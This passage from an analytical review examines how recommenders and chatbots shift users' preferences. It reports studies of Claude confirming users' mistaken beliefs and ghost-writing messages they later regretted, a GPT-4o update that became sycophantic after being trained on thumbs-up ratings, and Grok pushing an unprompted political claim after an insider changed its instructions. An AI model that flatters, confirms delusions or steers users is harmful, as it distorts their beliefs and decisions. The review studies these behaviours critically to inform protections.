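Here $r_{tj}$ is her rating of book $j$, from one to five stars, and $m_{tj}^i$ is how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. Her normal range is her recent average plus or minus two standard deviations. She counts as having changed if her preference goes above this range and later falls below it. The barrier to exit is the sum of her preference scores in between.

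Suppose her normal range for thrillers is 2 to 10. In one period she scores 11, then 8, 6 and 4, and finally 1. Her barrier to exit is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18. If she had gone from 11 to 5 and then to 1, the barrier would have been 5. The idea is that a system that adapts easily lets her move on after fewer ratings.

Among about 50,000 users who had changed in this sense, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year after adjusting for how many books they rated, which compounds to about 43% over 20 years. Rystrøm had predicted an increase, reasoning that companies make money by keeping customers predictable.

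The trend is statistically clear, but it requires some strong assumptions to count as evidence about Amazon's software:

- Ratings have to represent what the recommender responds to. Amazon's system also uses purchases and browsing, which probably matter more, and many customers rate books to inform other shoppers.
- The users have to be typical. The study covers about 50,000 of some 15 million people, because the measure requires many ratings and a change of preference. Anyone whom the recommender had kept in one category for good would be missing from it.
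- The recommender has to be the cause. The data don't include a single recommendation, and there is no similar shop without a recommender for comparison. Readers may have started to lose interest in categories more gradually for other reasons, such as the growth of long series.

Rystrøm accepts most of these problems and says that the study does not provide a "smoking gun". The study is mainly valuable because it tries to measure difficulty of change directly, which none of the feed experiments did. The same paper describes a study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by a university. The range of films that users saw narrowed slightly over time, but less for people who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. A fall in variety therefore does not show by itself that a recommender caused it.

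### What the system gains from a changed user

Even proof that a system changes people's preferences would not explain why it does so. X's promotion of conservative posts could reflect its owner's wishes, an objective that rewards engagement, or both. Some evidence suggests that the promotion began before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly 2 million daily users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed, and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. An engagement objective could produce this pattern if right-wing politicians wrote more engaging posts, but the experiment did not test what caused the amplification.

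Russell's argument also requires that changed users be worth more to the system than unchanged ones. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. That gain may have come entirely from showing people more popular posts, since the average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes. To test whether the shift in opinions contributed, researchers would have to show the same feed to people whose opinions had shifted and to similar people whose opinions had not, and compare how much each group used it. X could run that test on its own users, but outsiders would have to recruit and pay thousands of people, and X could change the algorithm halfway through without telling them.

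## Conversation logs and incidents from chatbots in public use

Outsiders who study a feed have to recruit and pay participants, but a chatbot's developer already holds its users' conversations, including requests that no experimenter would think to assign. Because these logs have no control group, they are better evidence of what happens than of what the chatbot caused.

### A week of conversations with Claude

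In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic, so the company was in effect studying its own product.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure her into thinking that economic needs matter more than the trees. Or she could keep her beliefs and values but, short of time, ask the chatbot to draft a public comment and submit one that misstates her position.

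The researchers could seldom tell from a log what someone's values were, so they measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as coding help. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each of the three effects in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so that no researcher had to read a user's chat.

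The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

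Distorted actions have the highest mild and moderate rates but the lowest severe rate, probably because a single conversation rarely covers several areas of someone's life.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of some kind varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary), about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. An average over all uses is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks about her marriage.

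The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. The researchers checked Opus against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, but the second figure counts a moderate conversation rated severe as a success. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it found, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule out that error rate. Some cases were also missed. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

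The potential was higher when users seemed to be in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority, which fits the worry that the people who are easiest to influence are also the most exposed. But Opus rated the user's vulnerability and Claude's replies from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

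### Potential and harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's position with a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and most of what the patient knows about her illness, so the potential is high, but it does her no harm if the doctor acts in her interest.

The researchers also looked for signs that users' beliefs or actions had actually been distorted, such as a user reporting or regretting an action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). Typical cases included people who came to believe they were under coordinated surveillance and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages.

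These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may not return to tell the chatbot. They also don't show that Claude caused the harm. Users often arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it, and some would have acted on it anyway. Claude rarely invented claims outright. The most common problem was that it agreed with users, followed by false precision about things it could not know, such as what an absent person was thinking.

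### Asking for a message and sending it

In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages. A user would describe the latest exchange and ask what to say. Claude wrote the whole reply, including the emojis, and told the user when to send it, such as after waiting three or four hours. The user accepted the text with little or no change, then returned with the other person's answer and asked for the next message. This often went on for 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

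The researchers could see users' requests but not what users sent, so in most cases they could only infer that people sent the messages. In another group of about 50 conversations, users said they had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it. The summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me", but the software that wrote the summaries produced these as illustrations, not exact quotations.

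These users delegated their decisions to Claude, whereas the late-night viewer's app works against a limit she set for herself. Anthropic describes the users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude complying. A man may want the same relationship as before, but his messages now reflect whatever Claude was trained to favour in a message, and the woman who receives them is getting to know him through words he didn't write.

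However, accepting advice can be a way of pursuing one's own aims. People hire lawyers to write their letters, and a shy person may find that a drafted message comes closer to what he means than anything he could write himself. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not harmful in itself and that losing a skill need not be. They give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

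The reply should change how the table is read, because the table's last row mostly measures how much users delegate. A user who handed over dozens of decisions and got excellent advice every time could still receive a high rating.

Delegating to an adviser helps a person only if the adviser's aims are close enough to hers, or if she can tell when they are not. A driver soon notices when GPS has sent her to the wrong town, but someone who sends her sister a message drafted by a chatbot may never learn how her sister would have reacted to her own words. She is also less likely to notice a problem if she has stopped comparing the draft with what she wanted to say.

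Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that remembered a user's values might be less likely to distort them. They analysed each conversation separately, so their study can't show whether memory makes distortion less likely or more likely.

### Users rate these conversations highly

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of potential and consistent across subjects, so a preference for some subjects, such as relationships over code, does not fully explain it.

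Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Like the converted Bob in the mathematical example, they were judging the conversation by beliefs it had helped to form.

Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and they reward the chatbot when its answers score well. If people give slightly higher ratings to answers that settle a question for them, training can make the chatbot settle questions habitually. Users also rate answers before they know the consequences. A user may approve of a message the chatbot drafted to her sister as soon as she reads it, and regret it only after her sister replies.

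Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. They then picked the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger selections of the 32. The share of disempowering answers among the winners hardly changed as the selections grew, which suggests that the preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them. Anthropic had trained it to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the bias towards such answers in raw ratings. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect.

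Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of it. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and new models alone should have caused an abrupt change. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people giving ratings may also have changed, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users have a reason to report them, and personal conversations then make up more of the sample. These data can't show whether the risk to an average user grew.

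### The flattering ChatGPT update

An update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 shows what can happen when a company gives such ratings more weight. The update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

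OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

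The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests before release. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

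This is the best real example of a proxy objective changing a chatbot in a way its developer did not intend. It resembles the simulations in which a chatbot trained on artificial users' approval learned to encourage their bad habits. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own early assessment, in which the company wrote that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects.

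Personal data played a smaller role than in the simulations, where the chatbot singled out the people it could exploit. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general. The new reward combined everyone's ratings, so the update made the chatbot more flattering overall. OpenAI hasn't reported how many users acted on the flattery or what happened to them.

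The company noticed within days because the behaviour was obvious. A milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in use for months.

### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising a political claim that users had not asked about. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes a user on X who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then turned to "white genocide" in South Africa.

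xAI blamed an employee who had changed Grok's standing instructions in the early hours of 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). The employee had got round the company's review process, and xAI promised further checks. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out, so the review process had apparently failed twice in four months. xAI afterwards published Grok's standing instructions, which lets outsiders look for similar changes.

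Grok had not learned this behaviour from users' ratings, and it did not use personal data to choose its targets. The incident shows how easily an insider can change what a chatbot tells a large number of people. It does not show whether any of them changed their minds, and a claim so out of place probably persuaded few. An instruction limited to conversations about South Africa would have been much harder to notice, because users would have expected Grok to discuss the country's politics.

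### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (November 2024) advised readers to be sceptical of OpenAI's statement that it was not currently interested in putting advertisements into ChatGPT, noting that Facebook and Instagram had also started without them. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026.

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so the August figure comes to less than a dollar a year per user, and OpenAI has plenty of reason to increase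 it.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched advertisements in its American test to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to advertisements. A screen shown to users also listed memory among the things that shape what they see, so the personal facts that ChatGPT stores to improve its answers could help select advertisements too. Users could turn off this personalisation, and those on the more expensive plans saw no advertisements.

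*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and was accepting some advertisements for health and finance. At first, it had kept advertisements out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an August policy under which ChatGPT asks users before it personalises advertisements. If they decline, it chooses advertisements using only the current topic, their general location and their type of device. It is unclear whether this policy applies in every country.

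OpenAI has promised that advertisers do not receive anyone's conversations or memories, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. It has also promised that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and appear separately from them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design that fits the second promise. One system writes the reply, while another, which includes a language model that interprets the chat, finds suitable advertisements.

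The revenue gives the company a motive to steer people towards advertisers, and it can use past chats to choose which advertisement to show each person, but none of this is evidence that ChatGPT's answers do this steering. If the company keeps its promises, its advertising influences people in the same way as other targeted advertising, though it may use more intimate data.

OpenAI has also reported that its early test had no effect on users' trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. This is weak reassurance, because people may not notice when a chatbot steers them. In the book experiment described earlier, readers rated the chatbot that pushed sponsored titles as highly as the neutral one. Test users had also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

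A newer product comes closer to that experiment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the business. The promise about ChatGPT's own answers does not obviously cover what such an agent writes, and a business that pays for one presumably wants it to sell. The user has at least clicked on something labelled as an advertisement, but in the book experiment most of the persuasive effect remained despite labels and a warning. How persuasive Sponsored Agents are in practice is unknown.

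Outsiders could check the promise about ordinary answers without OpenAI's help. They could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from many accounts before and after a company starts to advertise, and record how often it recommends that company's products and how favourably it describes them. They would also need to ask about similar companies that had not advertised, because OpenAI often updates its models, which could also change the recommendations.

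## Tests of protections: disclosure, user control, redesign and law

Warnings, user controls, better-designed systems and laws could all help people who may be steered by a personalised system, but they act on different parts of the problem. Disclosure is meant to weaken the system's influence by telling people about it, without changing the system's data or objective.

### Labels, warnings and lessons

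The simplest disclosure is that a chatbot is a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a permanent banner with an "AI-generated" label. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

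Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who had read the instructions argued back more and viewed the campaign less favorably. A dishonest campaign would be unlikely to publish such instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of this kind to be binding and open to audit.

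People may not need to see a chatbot's instructions to gain some protection against its persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short general warning that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that such models may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection.

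Orchinik and Rand report that the warnings reduced opinion change by 48%. On average, unwarned people moved 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced that by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The 48% figure is higher because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic before averaging. The chatbot also argued against nearly everyone's first answer, so people who merely drifted back towards the middle counted as persuaded. The warnings may therefore have removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

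Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson rather than a warning. Some of their 274 American participants took the lesson, in which they played the part of a language model being trained, partly on examples of persuasive and manipulative text. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a cause, or recommended hotels while favouring some of them. The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the people without the lesson were persuaded, about 37% of those with it would be. The margin of error is very wide, from 1% to 66% lower odds. Persuasion fell in all three tasks, so the lesson seems to have made people more resistant to the charity request as well.

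### When people know and it makes little difference

Flattery is harder to counter. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as reasonable. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, and were less keen to use it again. But they were about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

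The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The most detailed warning lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, so they can't rule out a worthwhile reduction. No group used a chatbot that didn't flatter, so the experiment also can't show what share of the flattery's effect the warning removed.

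Warnings about personal data have done no better. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed political advertisements to 1,767 people in three studies. Participants rated advertisements that matched their openness to experience as more persuasive. A pop-up warning that the text seemed written to appeal to them made no meaningful difference, and each study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 5% reduction. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* had earlier found that telling people about their own personality helped them spot such advertisements, but it did not measure persuasion. The 2025 result suggests that spotting them may not be enough. However, the studies relied on ratings, and someone can still like a well-matched advertisement while taking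 the warning seriously.

These results help explain why the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had no significant effect. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels but did not use them to judge the chatbot's advice. The chatbot was also still free to persuade, and its tactics hardly changed, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labels also did not supply the information the chatbot left out, so a reader who knew that one novel was sponsored still had only the chatbot's flat descriptions of the other four.

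Warnings may work better when people have an opinion to defend. That would fit their success in politics and their failure with unfamiliar books and welcome flattery. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that people's initial support for a policy changed how much the disclosure helped, which counts against this explanation. The experiments also differed in many other ways, and none tested the explanation directly.

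A warning about bias can also make good advice less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT gave them the view most economists hold. People who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party corrected their belief 28% less than people who had read nothing. Among those most sure of the mistake, 22% of people who had read the warning abandoned it, compared with 34% of people who had read nothing.

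More specific warnings might avoid some of this damage. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people doing a medical task followed fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when they learned how often it was wrong than when they learned how often it was right, although the two figures contain the same information. Giving the error rate is an improvement only if people still follow the correct suggestions.

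It is also unclear how long any warning would keep working, because people in these experiments saw it in a single session. A daily chatbot user might stop noticing the banner within a week.

### Feed controls and the effort they take

Feed controls act on a system's predictions by letting people say what they don't want, instead of leaving the software to infer it from what they watch. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, found that the "Not interested" button was the explicit feedback people used most often, though some thought platforms responded to it slowly or not at all. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested TikTok's version with automated accounts. It notes that real users may be less persistent than these accounts, and that a statistically significant effect can still disappoint them.

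*Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a months-long test with real users in the United States and Canada. People could tell the system what they wanted to see, mostly by tapping suggested replies (76% of interactions). On their own, the suggested replies raised clicks on the controls by 3.3% but did not significantly improve the feed. The feed improved when the system also stored people's dislikes and blocked posts that matched them. How often people use a control is therefore a poor measure of whether it works.

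Shirali's model, described in the section on theory, shows how much effort a control can save. His listener wants calm music while she works, but the app keeps offering a distracting singer. Let $r_b$ be the value to her of accepting calm music and $r_a$ the smaller value of accepting the singer. If the tastes of other listeners make the app strongly favour the singer, refusing him is worthwhile only if her effective horizon, measured in recommendations, is

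$$\tau > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9.9, she has to look more than 100 ahead, although she also loses less by giving in.

Now suppose the app adds a button that costs her a little effort, $c$, and brings her no direct benefit. Pressing it tells the app what sort of listener she is, and shortens the horizon she needs by the fraction

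$$\frac{r_a}{r_b} \cdot \frac{\ell_b}{\ell_a} - \frac{c}{r_b}$$

where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are how long she listens, on average, once she accepts the singer or calm music. With values of 8 and 10, an effort of 0.5, and listening times of 20 and 5 minutes, the button shortens her horizon by only 15%, from 5 recommendations to 4.25. If the singer held her for 6 minutes instead of 20, it would shorten the horizon by 62%. In this model, a button therefore helps least against the most absorbing content.

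A user can also protect herself by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who cuts her chance of clicking by a fixed factor each time she finds that her opinion has moved too far from where it started. If the recommendations stay far enough from her original view, she eventually stops clicking, and the feed can then influence her only through her friends. The result depends on the generous assumptions that she can measure how far her opinion has moved and that it drifts back once she ignores the feed. Someone who has lost the patience for films after a year of short clips may not notice the change, and closing the app may not reverse it.

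### Memory settings

Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saves most of its memories without the user asking. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) confirmed this in a larger collection of 7,051 updates. Users had directly requested fewer than 5% of them.

Asking a system to forget something often fails too. *HEAMS* (2026) tested memory systems for AI agents with 100 requests to delete a fact and 164 to change one, counting only facts that the agent had clearly known. Most requests had no effect. Agents also gave incomplete or inaccurate answers when users asked what they had stored. The researchers used their own set-ups, which may lack some features of the original systems, but the results are a good reason to let people edit a list of memories directly, as ChatGPT does.

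According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), companies usually let users edit memories or turn memory off, but rarely show which other memories the system derived from an entry or let users undo an action that the entry influenced. If a user deletes a note saying that she fears failure, she can't easily check whether the system has already used it to write a broader summary of her character.

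### Changing the objective

Redesign puts less of the burden on users because the operator changes the system's objective. In one of the two tests with real posts described earlier, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted made feeds less angry but removed opposing views. In the other, moving hostile posts down made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

Since people usually rate an answer before they know its consequences, an operator could ask them again a month later. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a similar rule, reflective endorsement. Under this rule, a system may follow only courses of action that the person would still broadly support at the end, judging by the preferences she has then. Asking later would help with the regretted message to a sister, but not with Bob, because he would judge by the views the system had given him.

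Kanwal and Tran therefore add a rule of bounded influence, which limits how far a system may change someone's preferences in the first place. It compares the system's policy, $\pi$, with a baseline policy, $\pi_0$, which represents how the person would otherwise have developed. The divergence at time $t$ is

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

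Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences, $\mathbb{E}$ is their expected value under each policy, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The system must keep every $\Delta_\theta$ below a limit $\delta_{\max}$ and their sum over the whole period within a budget $B$.

Suppose a user's liking for feature films is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a feed of short clips lowers it to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 over three months. If her liking would have stayed at 0.8 without the feed, the monthly divergences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. If she would instead have used a rival app that lowered it to 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the divergence is 0.05 each month and the total is 0.15. With a budget of 0.3, the feed breaks the rule under the first baseline but not the second.

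Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting. For tutoring software it might be a human tutor, since a pupil left alone would learn little. They also accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when the person is likely to come to harm anyway, as with addiction, because the rule would then restrict help as well as harm. An operator that chose its own baseline could also pick one that made its product look acceptable.

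The formula has problems of its own:

- **It compares averages.** A feed that is equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right leaves her expected position unchanged, so the divergence is zero. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this.
- **It keeps charging for old changes.** A lasting love of cello music adds to the total every month, so over a long enough period a single harmless change would use up any budget.
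- **It does not limit speed.** Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to prevent rapid shifts, but it limits the size of the gap, however quickly the gap opened.

The paper offers a framework and does not test it. The closest evidence is the simulation that penalised unsafe preference shifts in artificial users.

A shopping chatbot allows a simpler redesign. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the part that makes recommendations from the company's commercial goals, and having independent auditors inspect the chatbot's instructions. OpenAI says it already keeps advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers. Separation avoids the problem of measuring preferences, but the operator earns less whenever a biased answer would have sold more.

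### Limits that developers set for themselves

Some developers have rules for models that become too good at influencing people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks that includes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. The level concerns models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind tests models, including Gemini 3 Pro, against this level using methods from the study of finance, policy and health described earlier.

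Other laboratories have taken different approaches. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle the risk through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap by listing harmful manipulation among four large-scale risks that signatories must assess. All three companies have signed it.

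Thresholds of this kind are poorly suited to everyday steering. They are meant to identify models capable of severe harm, whereas a feed or a shopping assistant may slightly harm a very large number of people. The developer also decides whether its own model has reached the threshold, but Google DeepMind has published its test materials, so outsiders can repeat the experiments.

### What European law prohibits

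Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulative techniques has four main conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
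3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

A regulator could argue that the chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books meets the first condition, at least in the version instructed to hide its intent. The second is debatable, because the chatbot rarely lied, but one-sided descriptions do make an informed choice harder. The third is the easiest to show, since open persuasion led at least a third of readers to switch to a sponsored book. But the case does not meet the fourth, because the readers ended up with a different novel, worth about $7, that was probably as good as the one they would have picked.

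The result could change if the chatbot promoted expensive loans. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so many small losses might qualify together, but common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as manipulation. The harm condition keeps Article 5 from covering all high-pressure selling, and also from covering most of the steering that experiments have measured.

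A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. It could plausibly cover the airline chatbot that used a customer's lack of money to push a voucher, if losing $270 counts as significant harm to that customer. Exploiting loneliness is harder to bring under the ban because the article does not list emotional states.

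Consumer law may offer more protection to the reader of sponsored books. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that hide paid placement, even when they cause no significant harm, and a court could well apply the same principle to a chatbot's suggestions. But the company could comply by adding a label, and in the experiment a label left most of the effect in place.

### Feeds without profiling, and personalised prices

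Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that this requirement also covers advertisements, so users should be able to turn off targeting based on profiles.

The option to switch off personalisation helps only people who use it and keep using it. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, some users who had switched off personalisation turned it back on because the non-personalised feed was much less relevant and engaging. The experiments on Facebook and X also suggest that leaving a ranked feed does little in the short term to reverse any effect it has already had on people's opinions.

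Companies can also make the choice hard to keep. In October 2025, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. The European Commission relied on the same Act for its preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design. That case concerns features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, so it does not depend on proving manipulation, but the finding is not final. These two cases show more about how regulators can act against steering than anything prominent so far under Article 5.

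The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text, which often takes years.

In the United States, rules on personalised pricing, where a seller uses a customer's data to set her price, have come mainly from the states. New York began enforcing a disclosure law in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge from retailers. A shop that sets a price this way must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Most customers probably learn something new from this notice, unlike from a label on a chatbot, and it gives them a reason to check the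 price elsewhere. They cannot learn from it whether their price is higher or lower than other people's.
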